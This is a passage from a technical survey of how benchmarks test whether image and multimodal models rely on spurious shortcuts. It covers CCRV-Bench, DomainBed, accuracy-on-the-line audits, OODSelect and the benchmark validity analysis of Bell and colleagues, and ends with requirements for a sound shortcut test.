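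Qwen's 75.1% on the water scene is no better than a model would score by denying every causal link, and several smaller models had exactly the scores that this would produce. Eight worked examples raised Gemini's accuracy at finding the changed variable in the robot scene from 10.5% to 66.1%.

In a third task, models had to give the values of all the variables after a hypothetical change. Scores ranged from 80% to 99%, but a model can get many values right by repeating the original ones. Komanduri and colleagues found that most models did notably worse on the variables that should have changed as a consequence.

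*CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests more recent models on photographs of everyday scenes. The models must say what is causing what, what will happen next, what explains the present state, and what would follow from an intervention such as removing a support. The benchmark also repeats the questions under extra conditions. In one, symbols such as "Node_A" replace the names of the objects. In another, the model must also give the coordinates of the relevant object. A third adds a false statement about the picture, which the model has to reject. Answers earn credit in steps for the right objects, mechanism and conclusion.

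| Model | Ordinary questions | Symbols for names | Coordinates required | False statement added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.7% | 75.5% | 74.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 48.6% | 37.6% | 95.3% |
| Average of 14 models | 77.3% | 54.4% | 41.9% | 90.2% |

The three named models are nearly equal on ordinary questions, but Gemini 3.5 Flash loses far more when the names are removed. This suggests that it relies partly on the names, though they may not explain the whole drop. The model must also match each symbol to a region of the picture, and it could fail at that even if it understood the causes. Coordinates raise the same problem, since a model may know which object matters but be poor at stating its position.

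All 14 models scored higher with a false statement, which is surprising because the statement was meant to mislead. Gao and colleagues suggest that checking the statement may direct attention to the relevant evidence, but add that changes in the questions and the scoring may have contributed.

The benchmark has only 100 photographs, and GPT-5.1 both wrote the questions and scored the answers. In a check of 280 answers, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of three human judges 77.5% of the time on whether the whole answer was correct. Nobody carried out the interventions, so the reference answers describe what should happen according to ordinary physical knowledge. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can apply familiar physics to a photograph, whereas Causal3D's hypothetical scenes require a model to discover a new rule.

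### Would success here mean fewer shortcuts?

A model could draw every causal graph in Causal3D correctly and still use a shortcut to read the variables' values from the image, because the graphs describe the scene rather than how the model gets from the pixels to its answer. For example, it might correctly draw weight as a cause of a spring's deformation, but estimate a block's weight from a background that usually appeared with heavy blocks in training.

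Many spurious correlations also come from the way people collect pictures, which a causal graph of a single scene leaves out. A multimodal model may explain that umbrellas don't cause rain and still answer "rainy" when shown an umbrella in sunshine. Conversely, a classifier can become robust without being able to name causes. Researchers improved networks' results on Waterbirds by refitting the last layer, which only taught the networks to give the background less weight.

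Causal Triplet comes closest to connecting the two questions, because it pairs actions and objects differently in training and test. A network that recognises an action from the change it makes should keep its accuracy, but the ordinary network lost 60 points. ACRE's version with more lit machines is a similar test on much simpler pictures.

Causal3D could provide a more direct test, because both the equations and the backgrounds behind its images can be controlled. Researchers could render heavy blocks mostly against one background and light blocks mostly against another, train models on those images, and reverse the pairing at test. They could then compare each model's causal-graph score with how much accuracy it lost in judging weight. If the models with the best graph scores also lost the least accuracy, that would be evidence that understanding the causes in a scene helps a model resist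 shortcuts.

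## What audits of the benchmarks found

Researchers usually use standard collections of datasets to compare methods for avoiding shortcuts. For most of these datasets, nobody has measured how strong the spurious correlations are or how much they change between training and test. A method can therefore score well without resisting shortcuts, or resist them and show no benefit. Since 2020, several groups have examined the benchmarks for these problems.

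### DomainBed: ordinary training keeps up

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM and Group DRO. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into environments. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

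Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training scored 67.0% on average over the seven datasets, while the other methods scored between 65.5% and 67.2%. They tried three ways of choosing each method's settings, and no method's average beat ordinary training by more than a point under any of them. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets where they compared the two. They suspect the gain came from a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

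*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites DomainBed as showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, were more cautious, noting that the competing methods might also improve with the same network and training.

The averages hide a large difference between IRM's results on Colored MNIST and on the other six datasets. When the settings were chosen with images from the test environment, IRM clearly beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST but did 1.8 points worse than ordinary training on average on the others. Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven designed so that a new environment changes how a feature relates to the label. In the others, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, a new environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label goes with which image.

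DomainBed's results could mean that shortcuts do little harm once a network is well trained, or that most of the datasets contain few shortcuts that fail at test time. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Pretraining makes the scores even harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that DomainBed's rules don't properly account for pretrained networks, which may already contain information about the test environment. For example, a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from photographs, even if DomainBed leaves them out of the later training.

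### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence that shortcuts do little harm is a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern for a wide range of models on several kinds of data, including variants of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs.

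The line appears after researchers convert each accuracy with the probit function, which gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. They then calculate the correlation across models, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear trend.

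If shortcuts were common and harmful, we would expect out-of-distribution accuracy to fall in some cases as in-distribution accuracy rises. For example, a model that relied more on the background would do better on images with the usual backgrounds and worse on images with new ones. Researchers rarely saw this pattern, and some concluded that the way to make a model robust is simply to improve its in-distribution accuracy.

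In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025; ICLR 2026), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that accuracy on the line comes from the choice of test data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, gives one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must either reverse in the test data or become weak enough compared with the noise.

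An invented example shows why a small change is not enough. Suppose that 90% of the birds in a training set have their usual background. Model A hardly uses the background, and recognises 90% of birds on usual backgrounds and 88% on unusual ones. Model B relies on it heavily, and recognises 98% and 60%. Their overall accuracy depends on how many test images have the usual background:

| Share of images with the usual background | Model A | Model B |
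| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% (as in training) | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 79.0% |
| 10% | 88.2% | 63.8% |

Model B, which uses the background as a shortcut, is better in distribution and stays ahead until the share of images whose background matches the bird falls below about 78%. A benchmark that lowered the share to 80% would weaken the correlation but still rank model B higher. At 50%, where the background carries no information about the bird, model B is ten points behind.

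Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not penalise spurious features in this way. They audited the leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection built from real-world changes such as a move to a new hospital. A later study by some of the same researchers gives correlations of 0.81 for PACS when tested on sketches, 0.86 for chest X-rays from a source left out of training, and 0.89 for Beery and colleagues' wildlife pictures at a new camera location. All three would fail the audit's criterion, which Colored MNIST meets by design because its colours reverse.

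For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change the links between features and labels without anyone editing images. Such data can expose reliance on spurious features, as with the networks that learned to recognise the source of COVID-19 X-rays.

### A rising line can hide a shortcut

Whether accuracy on the line appears depends on the models compared as well as the test data. Suppose the example above also includes a weak model that ignores the background and recognises 70% of birds everywhere. At the 50% share, this model scores 70%, model A 89% and model B 79%. The correlation between these scores and in-distribution accuracy is now positive, at about 0.6 on the probit scale, even though model B's shortcut still leaves it ten points behind model A.

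This also happens with real models. The six CLIP models in the earlier CounterAnimal table rank in the same order on easy and hard backgrounds, but each loses between 9 and 30 points on the hard ones. A rising line shows that models that score higher on one set of images tend to score higher on the other. Some or all of them could still rely on a shortcut, so the line can't prove that a benchmark has no harmful shift.

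Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that because of the models they compared, earlier studies had missed cases where performance on unfamiliar data falls as performance on data like the training set improves. Teney and colleagues used Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of microscope images in which networks must detect tumours at hospitals not used in training. They took ten networks that differed only in their random training seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten more seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

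For nearly all of the ten networks, longer retraining was associated with higher in-distribution accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty when layers in a set responded to the same features. These models covered a much wider range of accuracies, which made the downward trend obvious. In some cases, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

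Plotting the same data differently made the trend disappear. On one graph of all ten networks, showing only the models retrained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band because in-distribution accuracy was similar while accuracy at the new hospital varied widely. A large earlier study had reported the same shape. Differences between the starting networks had hidden the trade-off within each of them.

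Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets and found inverse correlations in four, including Waterbirds. They say they can't tell how common such cases are. They applied the diversity penalty only to last layers, so the wide range of trade-offs on Camelyon17 comes from linear classifiers rather than whole networks.

Their findings are a problem for DomainBed because researchers who keep only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy discard models that are more robust but less accurate in-distribution. Teney and colleagues make the same criticism of Spawrious. Lynch and colleagues reported no correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on Spawrious, but the models they tested all had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

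The lack of a rising line doesn't make a benchmark good, because a shift can also be too severe. Teney and colleagues suggest an informal ordering:

| Shift | Typical pattern across models | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | Both accuracies rise together | ImageNet to a second version of ImageNet |
| Larger | Similar accuracy in distribution, varied accuracy after the shift | Sketches to photographs in PACS |
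| Larger still | One accuracy rises as the other falls | Camelyon17 |
| Extreme | Every model does badly after the shift | Infographics to quick drawings in DomainNet |

In the last case, the correlation is also weak, but the test can't distinguish a model that uses shortcuts from one that doesn't.

### Finding the images that the average hides

Even when the whole test set shows a rising line, part of it may show a falling one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, presented at NeurIPS, developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts:

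1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training data, and measure the in-distribution accuracy of each.
2. Record which out-of-distribution images each model gets right.
3. Choose a number of images, S, and search for the S images on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy.

Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so they give each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights gradually to minimise

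correlation + λ (S − sum of the weights)²,

where the second term keeps the total close to S. The weights end up near 0 or 1, which gives a subset.

In the wildlife pictures, the correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 images from the new location but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out looked more like the training data, such as bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower for each image dataset:

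| Dataset | Out-of-distribution images | Largest such subset | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the X-rays have a subset that makes up more than half of the test images. Its correlation was −0.60.

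A correlation measures the direction of a trend and how closely the models follow it, but not how steep it is, so these shares are easy to misread. Suppose a strong and a weak model both get 85% right on 50,000 images. On another 5,000, the weak model gets 60% right and the strong one 50%. Over all 55,000 images, the weak model scores 82.7% and the strong one 81.8%. The stronger model does worse on the whole subset, even though their accuracy differs only on the 5,000 images. The 77% figure therefore doesn't mean that a shortcut causes harm on 77% of the X-rays.

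### Would such a search always find something?

OODSelect looks for images that contradict the overall trend, and with enough images to choose from, some will contradict it by luck. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues took several precautions:

- They divided the models into separate groups for finding a subset, tuning the search and measuring the final correlation. If weaker models had got an image right by luck, the new models would probably not repeat the pattern.
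- They repeated the analysis with different families of network for the search and the final measurement. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions stayed the same.
- They chose subsets at random, which kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Subsets made of the images that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the falling lines.
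- They checked that a few unusual models were not responsible, by correlating the models' ranks instead of their accuracies.
- They compared subsets of different sizes, which they had searched for separately, and found that these shared more images than random subsets would.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but wrong labels, as well as spurious features, could produce a pattern that recurs in new models. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", a better model is more likely to answer "dog" and be marked wrong. The comparison with the most often misclassified images doesn't fully rule out wrong labels, because that group includes both mislabelled images and ones that are simply hard.

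Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also report a result that counts against wrong labels as the main cause. When they tested vision-language models zero-shot, they found positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If wrong labels caused most of the pattern, better vision-language models should have done worse on the subsets too. The researchers caution that this result doesn't prove such models are robust, because both sets of images may be equally unfamiliar to the models, or the models may have seen both in training.

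It's also hard to say which features are responsible. In the X-rays, the subset differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in how often devices such as tubes were visible, and in how often certain conditions of the lung lining appeared. These differences suggest possible causes, but nobody edited the images to test them. The researchers also had language and vision models describe the subsets of everyday images, but the results were inconsistent, and one suggestion for VLCS, a dataset of ordinary photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

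Running the same search on in-distribution test images would provide a useful comparison. If it found equally large subsets there, the falling lines would reflect general differences between strong and weak models rather than the change of environment. The abstract published by NeurIPS is suitably cautious. It states that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of images, whereas an earlier version stated that it "is often" one.

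### Benchmarks that disagree about methods

Benchmarks with a known spurious feature avoid some of these problems, but the best method often differs from one benchmark to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods and analysed eight benchmarks, six of images and two of text. Across methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with that on CelebA, and negatively correlated with that on NICO++, a large collection of objects in varied contexts. Deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer, came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++.

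The methods average 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but their scores are about equally spread out on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. So the disagreement between the benchmarks isn't explained by one being too easy to separate the methods.

Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training must do worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much the spurious correlation contributes to the difficulty of the task:

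K = log [ P(correct labels | images, reweighted model) / P(correct labels | images, ordinary model) ].

Both probabilities are for the worst group's test images. Training for the reweighted model gives more weight to images from small groups, which discourages the model from using the spurious feature. If K is well above 0, discouraging use of that feature helps a lot. If K is near 0 or negative, the worst group must be difficult for some other reason.

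| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and a higher number in the last column means agreement falls faster as the difference in K grows. ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. An ordinary network does about equally well on all the dataset's groups, so there is no worst group for a better method to help. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which suggests that shortcuts are not the main difficulty there and may explain why its ranking differs so much from the Waterbirds ranking.

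The agreement scores are based on only a few benchmarks. One of them, Citybirds, is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and the two share the highest score of 0.41. A benchmark is bound to look more consistent when the comparison includes a near-copy of it. Calculating K also requires group labels, so the approach can't assess a benchmark whose shortcuts are unknown.

Bell and colleagues advise people with a new dataset to calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this advice on eight datasets, comparing it with picking the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. Their advice gave the best worst-group accuracy on five datasets, counting one tie.

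The gains were small, though. Compared with averaging over all benchmarks, choosing by the closest one raised worst-group accuracy by a mean of 0.3 points over the eight datasets, but lowered it by 3.6 points on MetaShift. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks raised it by 0.8 points, so leaving out invalid benchmarks seems to matter more than finding the closest valid one.

### When the measure of bias uses a shortcut

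Research presented in 2025 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, found that image features unrelated to gender can also distort measures of a model's gender bias.

For example, suppose a test compares how often a model answers "doctor" for pictures of men and of women, and 60% of the men but only 20% of the women are pictured in a hospital. Suppose also that the model ignores gender and answers "doctor" for 80% of the hospital pictures and 10% of the others. It would then answer "doctor" for 52% of the men and 24% of the women. The test would show a gender gap of 28 points, all of it due to the backgrounds. If more of the women than the men were pictured in hospitals, the same test could hide a real bias toward answering "doctor" for men.

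The model in this example uses a shortcut, since people in hospital corridors are often patients or visitors. But it already treats men and women alike, so training it to do so would not help. Researchers would have to photograph or edit both groups in the same places to find out what it responds to.

### What a sound test needs

Each of these failures suggests a requirement for testing whether a model relies on a shortcut:

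- **A shift in the right correlation.** The suspected feature must stop predicting the label, or predict the wrong one. Many DomainBed datasets change the style of the images instead, so a model can use a shortcut and still do well.
- **Room for methods to differ.** Ordinary training should fail on some group, and the task should remain possible after the shift. ImageNetBG lacks a worst group, and some DomainNet shifts defeat every model.
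- **Results for parts of the test set.** An average over wildlife pictures hid 1,000 images on which better models did worse. Averaging over datasets likewise hid IRM's gain on Colored MNIST.
- **Varied models.** The comparison should include models with lower in-distribution accuracy and models from different stages of training. Without them, the trade-off on Camelyon17 disappears.
- **A stated rule for choosing settings.** On Colored MNIST, access to test images decides whether IRM appears to work at all.
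- **Control of other features.** A measure of gender bias is unreliable if the pictures of men and women also differ in their backgrounds.
- **A check on the suspected cause.** OODSelect can find images on which better models do worse, but someone still has to change the suspected feature in those images and see whether the answers change.

The requirements on varied models and on settings are hard to meet together. Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy can discard the robust ones, while choosing them by accuracy on the shifted data raises the same problem as with the coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.
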